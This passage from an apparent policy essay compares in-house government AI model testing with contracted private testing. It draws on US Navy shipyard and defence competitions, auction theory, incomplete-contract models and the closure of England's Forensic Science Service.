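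In its 1988 report, GAO accepted that a normal cost study counts only the government costs that would change. It also accepted that most of the public yards' staff and overheads would remain whoever did the work, because the country wanted the yards available in a war. It still wanted the bids to include those costs, because it thought leaving them out would give public yards an unfair advantage. It recommended adding the full cost of civilian staff pensions and a share of the cost of running the Navy's supply system.

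Congress wrote both into law in September 1988. Under the U.S. Code's *Overhaul of naval vessels* provision, now 10 U.S.C. 8684, public bids should include full pension costs, and a share of supply costs if private yards do not have equal access to Navy supplies. The Navy should add the cost of overseeing the contract to each private bid, then award the work based on the adjusted figures. Before then, the Navy had calculated such adjustments but awarded the work based on the original bid prices.

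By 1994 GAO was blaming the public shipyards' poor results partly on the requirement that they bid full cost, which its own recommendations had helped to tighten. It said private yards had a significant advantage because they could bid below cost, as long as the Navy considered them responsible contractors.

GAO's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Private yards were already winning most surface ships before the rules tightened, and two to ten of them had bid for each early ship. Public yards often did not compete, and both kinds of yard submitted prices for only 22 of the 43 surface ships in the programme by 1990. The full-cost rule may have discouraged public yards from bidding, but their low share of contracts does not show how often they lost on price.

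The results were also very different outside the shipyards. GAO's *Depot Maintenance* (1993) covers 71 competitions for other military repair work, of which public depots won 61%. Their bids were between 1% and 172% below the lowest private bid. (The percentages are presumably shares of the public bid, since no price can be 172% below another.) Defence auditors found that some public depots had underpriced their work, but the officials awarding the contracts ignored these findings because they were unsure what the auditors' certification meant.

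### Low bids and final costs

A bid below cost can be a bargain if the bidder absorbs the loss. GAO pointed out in a report on Navy shipbuilding contracts that such bids are lawful, but that officials must stop firms from recovering the loss through later changes to the contract or follow-on contracts.

In ship repair, there was a serious risk that the final cost would exceed the private bid. GAO's *Navy Maintenance* (1986) found that the total cost of 75 fixed-price overhaul contracts at private yards rose 63% between award and completion, from $594 million to $967 million. About three-quarters of the increase came from work that the original estimates had missed, so it is not evidence that the yards deliberately bid low and made up the difference later.

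A 63% rise would increase the hypothetical £80,000 bid to about £130,000. With monitoring, the private test would cost about £140,000, more than the government team's full cost. The cost of AI tests could rise similarly if the developer supplies a new version halfway through or if more expert red-teaming is needed after the first results.

Government estimates can be wrong too. By 1990 the Navy had final costs for 55 vessels in the competition programme, and GAO reported that these exceeded the award prices by $182 million, or 23%. Private yards accounted for $112 million of the overrun and public yards for $70 million. An official should therefore compare the expected final costs of the government test and the private bid, using past overruns where records exist.

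### What submarine overhauls cost

The Navy competition records show who won, which is weak evidence of who was cheaper. CBO tried to compare costs directly by examining 146 medium-sized overhauls of the same type, performed on Los Angeles class attack submarines between 1993 and 2017. The table gives average costs in 2018 dollars.

| Period | Private overhauls | Average private cost | Public overhauls | Average public cost | Private cost compared with public |
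|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | 17 | $10.7 million | 44 | $22.3 million | 52% lower |
| 1999–2006 | 5 | $26.1 million | 47 | $32.9 million | 21% lower |
| 2007–2017 | 7 | $52.1 million | 26 | $53.8 million | 3% lower |
| Whole period | 29 | $23.3 million | 117 | $33.6 million | 31% lower |

The average for the whole period partly reflects timing, because private yards did most of their overhauls in the 1990s, when the submarines were newer and overhauls cost less. If private yards had spread their work across the three periods as public yards did, the gap would be about 22%. CBO estimates a gap of 35% using a statistical model that adjusts for the age of the submarine and the maintenance plan in force. Private yards were cheaper over the whole period by either method, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

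It is harder to tell whether the gap closed after 2007, because by then the public yards had stopped reporting overheads for each overhaul. CBO had to estimate them from budget documents that leave out some costs, and it put them at about 35% of total cost. If they were still 48%, as under the old accounting system, private overhauls were 14% cheaper.

The result also depends heavily on one submarine, the USS *Toledo*, the only one that a private yard overhauled after 2010. Workers found serious damage, and the job took 541 days and cost $85.9 million. The other six private overhauls average about $46 million, roughly 14% below the public average. That comparison is still uneven, because those six took place by 2010 and many of the public ones came later, when costs were higher.

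CBO had published a preliminary analysis in September 2018. According to The Day's *CBO report finds submarine maintenance work less costly at private yards*, the analysis found that private yards were 38% cheaper overall and still cheaper in recent years. The Navy responded with new data showing that several recent private overhauls had cost more than its official database recorded. When CBO used the new data, the recent gap nearly disappeared.

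The Navy also revised its estimate that public yards cost about 20% less than private ones. After discussions with CBO, it changed its method and found that they cost nearly the same. CBO explains that private work can look expensive to a budget holder because the Navy has to find new money for a private overhaul while it continues to fund its own yards in full. That extra bill is relevant to a single overhaul, but it does not show which kind of yard uses fewer resources.

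An AI testing agency could easily have equally poor records. Unless it records the staff time and computing used for each test, nobody will be able to work out the full costs several years later. It also needs some record of quality, which CBO's data lacked. The Navy told CBO that quality was consistent across yards, but an AI agency has less reason to assume this because careless testing easily goes unnoticed.

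### Should a government team have to bid its full cost?

One of the two main arguments for full-cost bids is that a private tester has to recover its salaries, rent and overheads from its customers. If a government team with spare time only has to cover its extra costs, private testers have little chance of winning and may stop bidding. GAO's *Navy Maintenance* (1996) reports that private firms competing to repair Navy aircraft believed the public depots' prices did not reflect the total cost to government.

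The other argument is that marginal-cost bids reward an agency for having too many staff. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, gives the example of a government that has to clean a new building. Its own cleaners cost $10 per unit of floor area, counting all costs, and a contractor would cost $8, including contract administration. The cleaning department says the new building will add only $6 because its overheads will not increase. The Mackinac Center thinks the department should have to bid $10. It argues that public bodies often keep surplus capacity, which makes their marginal costs look unrealistically low, and that private firms would lose to marginal-cost bids even if they were far cheaper overall.

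The reply is that requiring a $10 bid does not save the government $10. If the department can clean the building for an extra $6, hiring the contractor costs the taxpayer $2 more. Wilson, Douglas and Martyn (1998) argue in *Cost Allocation and Pricing* that the best test is usually avoidable cost, meaning everything the agency would save if it stopped the activity. They worked for the Australian office that handles complaints about unfair competition from government businesses, and their paper covers both in-house bids and businesses that sell to the public. A full-cost rule can make a government unit turn down work it could do efficiently.

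Wilson and colleagues also explain that avoidable cost is close to full cost when spare capacity comes from a bad investment or a fall in demand, because the agency could sell the equipment. Any work that keeps the equipment in use should then bear its full cost. If the equipment was a sound investment for the agency's public duties, using its spare time costs little. They accept that private competitors may consider avoidable-cost pricing unfair, and suggest that agencies document how they allocate costs.

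To cost a government AI test, an official has to know why the testing team has spare time. A biology team may be idle in March because no developer has released a model, then have too much work in May. The government needs that capacity for the busy months, so marginal cost is the right figure for a test done in March. If a team has been half idle for two years, the government could make it smaller, and should count the salaries it would save as part of the test's cost.

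The marginal-cost rule seems right for single tests, provided that someone also reviews the size of the government team every year. Without that review, the Mackinac Center's objection is strong. The team would win every comparison because it had spare time, and it would keep that spare time because nobody counted its salaries. Even the Mackinac Center accepts marginal cost when the amount of work is extremely small, which describes one test better than a year's programme.

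The review should consider whether the AI testing team's least useful tests are worth what the government would save by having fewer staff. How busy the staff are may not show whether the team is the right size, because other departments could request tests they don't need if testing is free. From 1999 the Navy moved its yards to annual budgets, so the fleets no longer paid for each repair. CBO warned that the fleets would then send as much work as possible, including work they would not have requested at full cost. The yards would always be busy, so their workload would no longer show whether they were the right size.

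The case for full-cost figures is stronger when the government invites outside firms to bid against its own team, because preparing a bid costs money and firms need to know in advance how officials will compare prices. The figures should still leave out costs the government would bear whoever wins, or the agency may pay a contractor more than it saves. The Mackinac Center sensibly suggests that a disinterested third party calculate the government's costs, since the government's team has an interest in a low figure.

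### Costs that AI comparisons can easily miss

Several costs of an AI test may appear in neither the private bid nor the team's budget.

Computing can be a large cost, especially for agent tests, which may need many long runs. An official comparing the two options should check whether the bid includes computing, who pays if runs have to be repeated, and whether the developer lets government testers, but not contractors, use the model for free. Rented computing is a marginal cost, but a government team that owns its machines may pay little for another run until the machines are fully booked. After that, each run delays someone else's work.

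Security clearances are mostly a one-off cost, so the official can spread that cost over the tests the cleared people are likely to do. The delay may matter more than the fee, because a private tester whose staff cannot get clearances within the American framework's window of up to 30 days cannot do the test in time.

Secure rooms and isolated computer systems are often fixed costs, but a contractor who uses the government's facility still takes up space in it. If the facility is full, somebody else cannot run a test, and that loss counts in the comparison. If the government has no suitable facility, it has to include the cost of building one. Suppose an isolated system for agent tests costs £600,000, lasts five years and handles four tests a year. That adds £30,000 to each test, and a private tester that already has such a system may well be cheaper. Once the government has built the system,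 most of that cost no longer counts in later comparisons.

Officials may also spend a lot of time arranging access for contractors, because lawyers and senior testers may have to negotiate again with the developer over confidentiality, safeguards and publication. In the invented team, a tester who costs £200,000 a year costs about £4,000 a week, so three weeks of that tester's time on talks costs about £12,000. The government pays that salary anyway, but if the team is busy, the talks take time away from testing.

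These items could eliminate the private bid's £40,000 advantage in the earlier example. Suppose the £80,000 bid leaves out £15,000 of computing, and the government also has to spend £5,000 on the test's share of clearances, £8,000 on a secure room and £12,000 on access talks. With £10,000 of monitoring, the private test would cost £130,000, the same as the government team's full cost. In other cases, counting these items would favour the private tester, for example if it already had cleared staff and access to the model while the government had to arrange both.

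The £10,000 for monitoring, which is 12.5% of the bid in the invented example, also needs checking. CBO estimated that the Navy's contract-management workforce cost less than 1% of the value of its contracts, although this left out some headquarters oversight. The share is likely to be higher for AI tests, because they are much smaller than submarine overhauls and someone with technical skills has to read the records of the runs. Costs that are the same for both options don't affect the choice, so the official can leave out computing if both testers would rent the same computing at the same price.

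An official does not always need a precise estimate of every item. When GAO added pension costs to the winning public shipyard bids it examined, the bids rose by between $0.3 million and $8.6 million, and supply costs raised them by up to another $4 million. None of the awards would have changed, because the gaps between the public and private bids were larger than the corrections. An official can start with rough figures and refine them only if the missing items could plausibly reverse the result.

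## Choosing between direct allocation and a competitive tender

The people who supply the figures for a cost comparison have a stake in the result. A private tester wants a high price, and a government team may want to get the work or avoid it. An official can still collect these figures and assign the test directly, or can hold a competitive tender, which gives testers a reason to reveal how cheaply they can work. A tender takes time and money, though, and a low bid is poor value if the winner does less testing.

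### Three procedures

Under direct allocation, the official describes the test, asks the government team for its costs and private testers for a quote, and applies the marginal-cost rule. If the private testers have already agreed their rates, the process may take only a few days.

In a private tender, the official writes a specification that outsiders can price, publishes it, waits for bids, scores them and signs a contract. The government team does not take part.

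In a public-private competition, a government team bids against private firms. The United States has held thousands of these under Circular A-76, a rulebook from the White House budget office. Melese and Franck (2005) describe the steps in *A New Guide to Government’s “Make-or-Buy?” Decisions*. Officials first write a statement of the work and a plan for measuring performance. The government team then designs a leaner version of itself, known in the rules as the "most efficient organization", and estimates its cost. Private firms submit bids for routine work or fuller proposals for complex work. Officials compare these with the government team's figure, pick a winner and deal with appeals.

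| Procedure | What the official has to know | Who can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct allocation | The government team's extra cost and free time, the value of any displaced test, and a fair private price | The government team can understate its costs to get interesting work, or claim to be busy to avoid dull work. A private tester without a rival can quote far more than its cost. |
| Private tender | How to specify the test and recognise good work | Bidders can collude, promise more than they will deliver, or bid low and charge for changes later. Officials can write the specification to suit a favoured firm. |
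| Public-private competition | Everything a private tender requires, plus a reliable cost for the government team | The same people as in a private tender. The government team can also leave out costs or use inside knowledge of the work. |

A large advantage of a private tender is that the official does not need to know anyone's costs. A competition between public and private bidders loses part of that advantage. Knabe and Sørensen (2006), in *Outsourcing of Public Service Provision*, repeat advice from an earlier study that a public team should bid only if the agency separates it from the rest of the organisation and has rules for calculating and auditing the team's costs. Otherwise the agency can subsidise its own bid from another budget.

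### What competition is worth

Suppose private testers' costs for a test are spread evenly between £60,000 and £120,000, and each tester knows only its own cost. In a simple auction the price starts high and falls until one bidder remains. The cheapest tester wins, and receives roughly the cost of the second cheapest, because that is the price at which its last rival drops out. With n bidders, the expected price in thousands of pounds is:

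60 + 60 × 2/(n + 1)

The fraction arises because n random costs divide the range, on average, into n + 1 equal gaps, and the second-lowest cost is two gaps from the bottom. The expected price is therefore £100,000 with two bidders, £90,000 with three and £80,000 with five. Under standard assumptions, sealed bids produce the same average price because each bidder adds a margin to its cost.

The savings from extra bidders shrink quickly. A fourth bidder lowers the expected price by £6,000, a fifth by £4,000, and a sixth by less than £3,000, which may be less than the sixth tester spends on preparing its bid. Testers have to recover the cost of losing bids from the contracts they win, so the government probably pays for most of this bid preparation.

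An auction with very few bidders also achieves less than it appears to. The average tester's cost in this example is £90,000. An official who picked a tester at random, audited its costs and paid exactly that amount would pay less on average than in an auction with two bidders, and the same as in an auction with three. Few officials can audit a tester that accurately, and a tester that is reimbursed for whatever it spends has little reason to economise. Still, competition mainly makes up for not knowing what the work costs, and an auction with only two bidders does this poorly.

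The official also has to pay for the tender. Suppose a direct award for one test would cost £100,000, and a tender would take three weeks of a senior tester's time, worth £12,000. If the tender attracts five bidders, it cuts the price by £20,000 and saves the government £8,000 overall. With three bidders, it cuts the price by only £10,000, so the government loses £2,000. If one tender covered ten similar tests and attracted five bidders, it would cut the total price by £200,000, and the specification might take only a little longer to write.

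*On Publicly Provided Services* (Lehto, 2005) gives three reasons why putting single tasks out to tender is inefficient. The task may be small compared with the cost of contracting. Deciding exactly what to do may be the most important part of the job. The need may arise too quickly for a tender. Lehto discusses hospitals, schools and homes for the elderly, but all three reasons apply to an urgent test of a new model. A tender could easily use up the 30 days that the American framework allows.

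Tendering tests in batches avoids some of these problems, but a large batch can exclude small testers. IZA World of Labor's *Public sector outsourcing*, a survey of the research, describes the same difficulty with bus services, where contracts for several routes spread fixed costs but make it harder for small firms to bid. London held small, transparent auctions, while French cities held larger, less transparent ones. Operating costs started at the same level and ended up much lower in London, though contract size may not be the main reason, because the two systems also differed in other ways. For AI tests, batching by speciality seems sensible, for example a year of standard chemistry question sets, because few testers could bid for chemistry, biology and cyber work together.

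### How a government team limits the price

A government team can lower private bids without doing any of the tests. Suppose that, after counting displaced work and monitoring, the government team is a better choice than any private bid above £90,000. If private testers know this, they can't get more than £90,000. The table shows the average cost to the government, assuming it would pay a lone bidder up to £120,000 if it had no team of its own.

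| Number of bidders | Without a government team | With a government team | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120,000 | £90,000 | £30,000 |
| 2 | £100,000 | £87,500 | £12,500 |
| 3 | £90,000 | £84,400 | £5,600 |
| 5 | £80,000 | £78,800 | £1,200 |

The limit is most valuable when there are only one or two bidders, as is probably usual for demanding AI tests. If an agency bought 20 tests a year with two bidders for each, the limit would save £250,000. That would help to pay for a £2 million government team but would not be enough to justify one.

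Lehto (2006), in *The Choice between the In-House Provision and the Competitive Out-House Provision*, shows mathematically that a government should set the highest bid it will accept somewhat below its own cost, because bidders will then ask for less. In this example, the best limit is £75,000, halfway between the lowest possible private cost and the government's £90,000, however many testers bid. With two bidders, this limit reduces the average cost from £87,500 to about £83,100.

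The drawback of the lower limit is that, more than half the time, neither of the two testers can do the work for £75,000. The government team then has to do it, even if one of the testers would have accepted £80,000. An official will be tempted to phone that tester and make a deal, and if testers expect the call, they have no reason to bid low. The £90,000 limit is easier to defend, because refusing a higher bid is in the government's interest.

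Either limit works only if private testers believe that the government team could do the job. That team needs people with time for the test, access to the model and recent practice. For example, an agency with no cyber specialists left cannot credibly threaten to run a cyber test itself.

A competitive tender is pointless if the government team has spare time and could do one more test for £30,000, as in the earlier example, since that is half the lowest private cost here.

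### Savings in American defence competitions

The best evidence on public-private competitions comes from the US Department of Defense. *Bidding Behavior in the Department of Defense's Commercial Activities Competitions* (Snyder, Trost and Trunkey, 2001) covers 2,069 of the competitions that the department completed under Circular A-76 between 1978 and 1994. The work included warehousing, maintenance, data processing and social services. The average job employed 37 people, and most contracts ran for five years. A contractor had to bid at least 10% less than the government team to win, and the government teams won about half the time.

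Snyder and colleagues estimate that the competitions saved $1.55 billion a year in 1996 dollars, or 35% of what the work had cost before. Much of this came from the government teams, whose bids averaged about 20% below their own previous costs, presumably because they feared losing to outside bidders. Without that threat, they would have had no reason to offer any saving. The 20% average includes teams that lost, so the winning teams may well have cut more.

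The researchers also used their statistical model to estimate what other rules would have saved.

| Rule | Estimated saving a year |
|---|---|
| Contractors and the government team both bid, as they did | $1.55 billion |
| Both bid, and the government team may ask for more than its current cost | At most $1.44 billion |
| Only contractors bid, and the government keeps the work if none beats its current cost | At most $1.34 billion |
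| Only contractors bid, and the lowest bidder always gets the work | At most $0.98 billion |
| The government team gets all the work at the price it bid | $0.88 billion |

The difference between $1.34 billion and $0.98 billion is the value of being able to refuse every bid. In 31% of the simulated cases, even the lowest bid was higher than what the government was already spending. A government that had committed to outsourcing regardless of the bids would have lost money on those jobs.

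The department did not finish 40% of the more than 3,500 competitions it started, and abandoning those that were going badly could have biased the results. Snyder and colleagues examined this in a separate paper and found no evidence of such bias. The department may also have begun with the jobs where it expected to save most. The evidence on this is thin, but another study found that many of the Navy's remaining jobs resembled those it had already put out to competition, and were at bases that had held few competitions.

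The savings are less certain for other reasons. The researchers had no direct record of what each job had cost before, so they estimated it from the number of staff. They also used the winning bids rather than final costs, which can be much higher, as the Navy found with ship repairs. If the department moved displaced staff to less useful jobs, it saved less than the estimate suggests.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on quality. Officials decided almost all the competitions on cost alone, giving no weight to a bidder's reputation. Snyder and colleagues cite a small study of 30 competitions that contractors won. Base commanders rated the work satisfactory in 27 cases, and in the other three the contractor had defaulted. These ratings are reassuring for warehouses, where a commander can see whether supplies arrive.

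Later competitions produced similar results. Melese and Franck cite a study of competitions since 1995, which covered more than 65,000 civilian jobs and saved an estimated 44%. Contractors won 56% of the competitions, although by 2003 government teams were winning nearly twice as many as contractors.

An AI testing agency should not expect to save 35% or 44%. The defence teams had done routine work for years, and many had more staff than they needed. The American testing center, with its small budget, probably has little to cut. But once an agency has a large team doing the same standard tests every year, that team might also find cheaper methods if it could lose the work.

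The 10% margin also needs rethinking. Melese and Franck criticise the later version of the rule, which required savings of 10% or $10 million, whichever was smaller, for every kind of job. They argue that officials should instead estimate the cost of finding, managing and checking each supplier. Officials would then outsource more of the work that is easy to contract for and less of the work that is hard to contract for. On an £80,000 AI test, a 10% margin is £8,000, which is too little if monitoring costs £10,000 and negotiating the tester's access to the model costs £12,000, but too much if a program can check the results in an hour.

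### When buyers negotiate instead

Governments usually have to justify awarding a contract without a competition. Private companies can choose, so their choices give some indication of when competitions are useful. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined private building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 and found that buyers negotiated almost half of the contracts. It concludes that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few bidders are available. An auction can also keep the buyer and the builder from talking while the design is still open, so the buyer loses the builder's advice.

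This evidence shows which procedure buyers chose, not what the same buildings would have cost under the other one. The buyers were spending their own money, though, so they had reason to choose carefully. But an official would be spending taxpayers' money, and a private negotiation can hide favouritism or laziness.

The defence competitions give a little evidence in favour of secret bidding over negotiation. About a third of them involved negotiation, and Snyder and colleagues found that bids were lower when the department used secret bidding. They estimate that using secret bidding in every competition would have raised the annual saving only slightly, from $1.55 billion to $1.58 billion. Even that may overstate the gain, because officials may have negotiated the more complex and expensive jobs.

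Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimate that the costs of adapting a contract after the award average about 10% of the winning bid, much more than the costs of bidders' market power and private information. At that rate, adaptation costs on an £80,000 test would be £8,000, which is most of what the government gains by having five bidders rather than three. Writing a better specification might therefore save more than attracting another bidder.

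Expert red-teaming has all the features that make an auction risky. Testers can only find a model's weaknesses by testing it, so nobody can write a complete specification beforehand. Very few organisations can do the work. They may also know more than the official about which attacks are worth trying, and the official needs that knowledge before fixing the contract. Negotiating with one or two testers is probably better, provided the government team's own cost still limits the price.

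A standard question set is much easier to auction because the official can list the questions, the model version, the number of runs and the records the tester must hand over.

### Why a low price may buy less testing

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why private suppliers tend to be cheaper and why this can be a problem. Their theory concerns incomplete contracts, which leave out some of what the buyer cares about. A supplier can look for ways to cut costs, which may also lower quality, or for ways to improve quality. The contract covers neither, so the result depends on who has the right to approve a change. A private supplier can cut costs without asking, while a government employee needs permission from an official who will consider the loss of quality.

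In their model, effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces the value of the service by b(e). Effort i on quality adds β(i) to that value, net of its own expenses. A prime mark means the gain or loss from one more unit of effort. Each unit of effort costs 1, and people keep working on an improvement until another unit would bring them less than that.

| Who decides | Effort on cutting costs stops when | Effort on quality stops when |
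|---|---|---|
| Society, ideally | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private supplier | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Government employee | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

The private supplier cuts costs too much because it ignores b(e), the quality lost through cost cutting. It also does too little to improve quality, because it has to negotiate with the government for any extra payment and gets only half the gain. The government employee does too little to cut costs and too little to improve quality. Let λ be the share of the gain that the government could not get without that employee. If someone else could easily carry out the idea, λ is low and the employee has even less reason to pursue it.

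Suppose a private tester with a red-teaming contract finds that it can save £20,000 by using less experienced people, and that arranging this takes £10,000 of effort. The tester gains £10,000, but the weaker testing costs the public £16,000, so society loses £6,000. A government employee would have to persuade an official to accept the same change, which has a net benefit of only £4,000 before counting the effort. The employee could expect at most half of that as a reward, which is less than the effort required, and so would leave the method alone.

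The result is different for a better method. Suppose a new way of finding weaknesses is worth £30,000 to the public and takes £12,000 of effort to develop. The private tester can negotiate for half the value, £15,000, and so develops it. If λ is one half, the government employee would get only £7,500, which is less than the effort is worth, and so doesn't develop it.

Hart and colleagues conclude that private supply is always cheaper in their model, but its quality can be higher or lower. The case for government is strongest when cutting costs does a lot of harm to quality, and either government employees have good incentives or there is little scope for better methods. Private supply is better when cutting costs does little harm, or when there is little to cut and government employees have weak incentives.

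The first part of the case for government applies to red-teaming, because a report of no failures may reflect either a safe model or little effort. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a serious weakness, which a thorough team would find 90% of the time and a careless team 30% of the time. After a clean report, the chance that the model has the weakness is about 9% if the team was thorough and about 41% if it was careless. The two reports could look the same, and the careless team would probably have bid lower.

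Lehto (2006) models a problem that arises even when the tester is skilled. The model assumes that once work begins, only the supplier learns what is needed. A public team responds to what it learns, while a private supplier does what the contract requires. A red team that finds an unexpected weakness partway through testing should probably drop its plan and investigate, but a private team working for a fixed price has little reason to do so unless the contract pays for it. In the model, more uncertainty about what will be needed favours using a public team, and more bidders favour buying from a private supplier.

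These models make favorable assumptions about government. Lehto assumes that a public team pursues the public interest, and Hart and colleagues first assume an honest government, then relax that assumption. A politician who takes bribes may contract out too much, because a firm will pay more for a lucrative contract than a manager will for an insecure public job, while a politician who rewards supporters with public jobs will contract out too little.

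Monitoring can help, but it adds to the cost. Knabe and Sørensen show that a private supplier needs closer monitoring to reach the same quality, because it has a reason to divert effort from the service to cutting costs. Its workers will also want more pay for working harder. Buying is cheaper only if the savings exceed the cost of the extra monitoring and the higher pay, which is less likely when quality is hard to measure.

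Knabe and Sørensen also show that ownership does not matter if contracts are flexible enough. The government could get the same result from its own employees as from a private supplier by letting the employees keep part of any saving or requiring the supplier to give part of it back. Public pay rules seldom allow such bonuses. It is easier to pay a private red team for its time and let it keep little or nothing of what it does not spend. This would remove much of the team's reason to stop early, but it would also weaken its reason to keep costs down.

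### Reputation, repeat business and innovation

A private tester that wants more work has a reason to test carefully. If careless testing would save it £20,000 now, but being caught would cost it £100,000 in future profit, it will do the job properly as long as it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%.

A tester's mistakes can damage its reputation only if they are discovered, and how likely that is depends on the test. If a red team reports that a model's safeguards are strong and users get around them soon after release, it will be clear that the team missed something. If a tester wrongly reports that a model cannot help with a biological weapon, the mistake may never be discovered, or may be discovered only through a disaster. Reputation is therefore a better protection against poor testing for safeguards than for dangerous abilities. It also works only if the buyer considers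 past performance, so a tender decided on price alone loses this protection.

Competition works best when the buyer can judge quality. Hart and colleagues point out that if buyers can do this and can choose among many suppliers, a private supplier has the right incentives, because it loses money when its quality falls. They are less sure that competition helps when the government buys on everyone's behalf, because the government can replace a bad public manager as well as a bad contractor.

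The effects of competition between British hospitals depended on what they competed over. According to IZA World of Labor, reforms in the 1990s had hospitals negotiate contracts on price, volume and quality. Costs and waiting times fell where competition was stronger, but harder-to-observe aspects of care got worse. In the 2000s, the government fixed the price of each treatment and let patients choose a hospital. Quality then rose where competition was stronger, without an increase in cost. The hospitals were mostly public, and the data from the 1990s are weak, but the contrast fits the theory well.

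An AI agency could copy the later reform by fixing the price of a test and letting testers compete on quality. It could judge quality, for example, by giving each bidder an older model with weaknesses the agency knows about and counting how many the bidder finds. This trial would take work to prepare, and testers might become good at it without being good at testing new models, but the official would still learn more from it than from a written proposal.

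Innovation is probably the strongest argument for private testers. Testing has to change as AI models change, and the theory suggests a private firm has more to gain from inventing better methods. IZA World of Labor reports that competition has encouraged innovation in education and health care. But government testers have motives that the theory leaves out, such as scientific reputation and concern about the danger, and these may matter a great deal in a small expert team.

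The survey finds that outsourcing usually lowers costs and tends to work well for services that are easy to specify, such as rubbish collection and road maintenance. For services that are hard to specify, such as prisons and job placement, the evidence leans towards public provision, though some outsourcing has succeeded. The survey recommends judging these services case by case.

### When each procedure fits

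Direct allocation to the government team is best when the team has spare time and its marginal cost is clearly below any likely bid. It also suits urgent tests and tests that the testers will have to redesign as they go. Somebody outside the team should check its cost figures from time to time, because there are no competing bids to compare them with.

If the government team is fully booked and only one or two private testers could do the work, a negotiated direct award makes more sense than a tender. Before negotiating, the official should know what it would cost to move the government team onto the test, and should be willing to move it if the private tester's price is too high.

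A private tender needs several capable bidders, a specification that will last and results that officials can check. In the example above, a tender for a single £100,000 test was worth its cost with five bidders but not with three. A year's supply of standard question sets is a good candidate for a tender. For harder tests, officials should give quality a large weight in the scoring or set a fixed price, because the cheapest bidder may be planning to do the least work.

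Public-private competitions suit large amounts of routine work that a government team has done for years and could realistically lose to a private bidder. They are a poor way to discipline a team that does reserved tests, because everyone knows the government will keep those tests whatever the bids are. They are also too slow and expensive to hold for a single test. An agency might hold one every few years for its standard tests, once its records show what each test costs.

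Before transferring the work, the agency should also consider the next tender. If a private tester wins everything and the government team disbands, that team won't be there to limit the price when the contract ends. The loss is small if there are five good bidders, but with only one it would be £30,000 a test in the example above.

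## Keeping specialist testers available without overpaying

A tender also affects who can bid next time. A private tester that loses has to find other work for its specialists, and some will leave for the winner or for a developer. Security clearances lapse, and the tester's software falls behind the newest models. When the contract ends, the winner may be the only tester still able to do the work.

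Suppose an agency needs 20 cyber tests a year. Supplier A bids £80,000 a test and supplier B bids £90,000, so giving all 20 to A instead of B saves £200,000. If B then closes its team and A raises its price to £100,000, the agency pays £400,000 more the following year, twice what it saved.

Keeping specialist testers available costs money, and a government can easily overpay for a team that it seldom needs or that is no longer good. A government team loses people when its budget or pay falls behind, while a private team breaks up when orders stop. Officials should therefore assess the case for keeping each separately.

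### The closure of the Forensic Science Service

Forensic science in England and Wales went through this process over about fifteen years. The Forensic Science Service, a publicly owned laboratory, did most of the work that police sent to outside laboratories. By late 2010 it was losing about £2 million a month, despite a £50 million grant that began in 2009. In December 2010 the Home Office minister James Brokenshire announced in *Forensic science*, a statement to Parliament, that the government would wind it down. He said its costs were far higher than its commercial rivals' and police spending on outside laboratories would keep falling. He wanted private firms to compete "to provide innovative services at the lowest cost". The service closed in March 2012.

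The Commons Science and Technology Committee's 2011 report, quoted in Forensic Photoshop's *FSS Report from the House of Commons* (2012), instead blamed the losses mainly on a shrinking market. Police forces were doing more of the work themselves, and the framework agreement through which they bought the rest had pushed prices down without accounting for the value of complex work. The committee also thought ministers had not sufficiently considered the capacity of private providers, according to UK Parliament's *MPs criticise government plans for Forensic Science Service closure*.

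Many of the specialists did not move to the remaining laboratories. Prospect's *Forensic science under MPs’ microscope* reports evidence from Helen Kenny, a former union official at the service, that more than half of its scientists had left the profession. The figure is not an official count, and her union represented these scientists.

The private market shrank further after the closure. The National Audit Office's *The Home Office's oversight of forensic services* (2014) cites estimates that police spending on outside laboratories fell from £104 million in 2012–13 to £81 million in 2014–15. Spending on the police forces' own laboratories rose from £113 million to £122 million. Unless police laboratories did the work much more cheaply, work moving to them would account for only about two-fifths of the fall. Budget cuts, lower recorded crime and more selective ordering of tests also played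 a part. Some small suppliers left the market. Private firms complained that they had to recover their rent through their prices, while police laboratories could use police buildings for free. The auditors could not find any figures on the police laboratories' costs to compare.

Larger suppliers failed later. Key Forensic Services went into administration and found a buyer in 2018. In 2019 a Lords committee warned that major providers would soon go out of business (UK Parliament, *Forensic science and the criminal justice system*). In 2024 Cellmark, one of the biggest providers, ran into financial trouble and its main rival, Eurofins, bought it. The Competition and Markets Authority cleared the purchase (*Full text decision Eurofins Cellmark*). *Eurofins’ Cellmark buyout saved by ‘exiting firm’ defense despite UK market heft* (McNelis, 2024) reports that the two firms together held 80 to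 90% of the market, but that the authority accepted that blocking the deal would leave customers no better off.

Mark Pearse, a director of Eurofins, said in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025) that old contract prices had left Cellmark's costs far above its income. He said police leaders had put the cost of its leaving the market without a plan at about £30 million. He also estimated that the market had grown from £60–65 million in 2019 to £100–110 million, mainly because suppliers had renegotiated their prices and terms. That is an increase of at least half, without adjusting for inflation. Pearse has an obvious interest in calling the old prices too low, but his account fits the invented example, in which low prices drive out suppliers and the survivors then charge more.

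By February 2026 Eurofins had over 80% of outsourced forensic work, according to UK Parliament's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*. The Lords committee feared that the regulator might hesitate to punish a firm the police could not replace. Rare skills such as textile fibre analysis were at severe risk, largely because the police ordered too little of this work to make it commercially viable. The government now plans to make a new National Police Service responsible for forensics, according to the Home Office's *White paper sets out reforms to policing*. The service may struggle to find specialists. The forensic scientist Angela Gallop, who opposes police control of the work, says high-level expertise is now extremely difficult to find in England and Wales (The Justice Gap's *Why is the government ignoring evidence-based reports warning against police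 control*).

Keeping the old service might not have been cheaper. It was losing about £24 million a year, and Pearse told the Lords that the Dutch national forensic institute had overspent its €114 million budget by €29 million in a year. But in England and Wales, 43 police forces each decided which forensic work to buy and which to do in-house, and nobody was responsible for whether the suppliers would survive. Demand for AI testing is growing, so a supplier that loses a government contract has a better chance of finding other customers than a forensic laboratory had.

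### What a government standby team is worth

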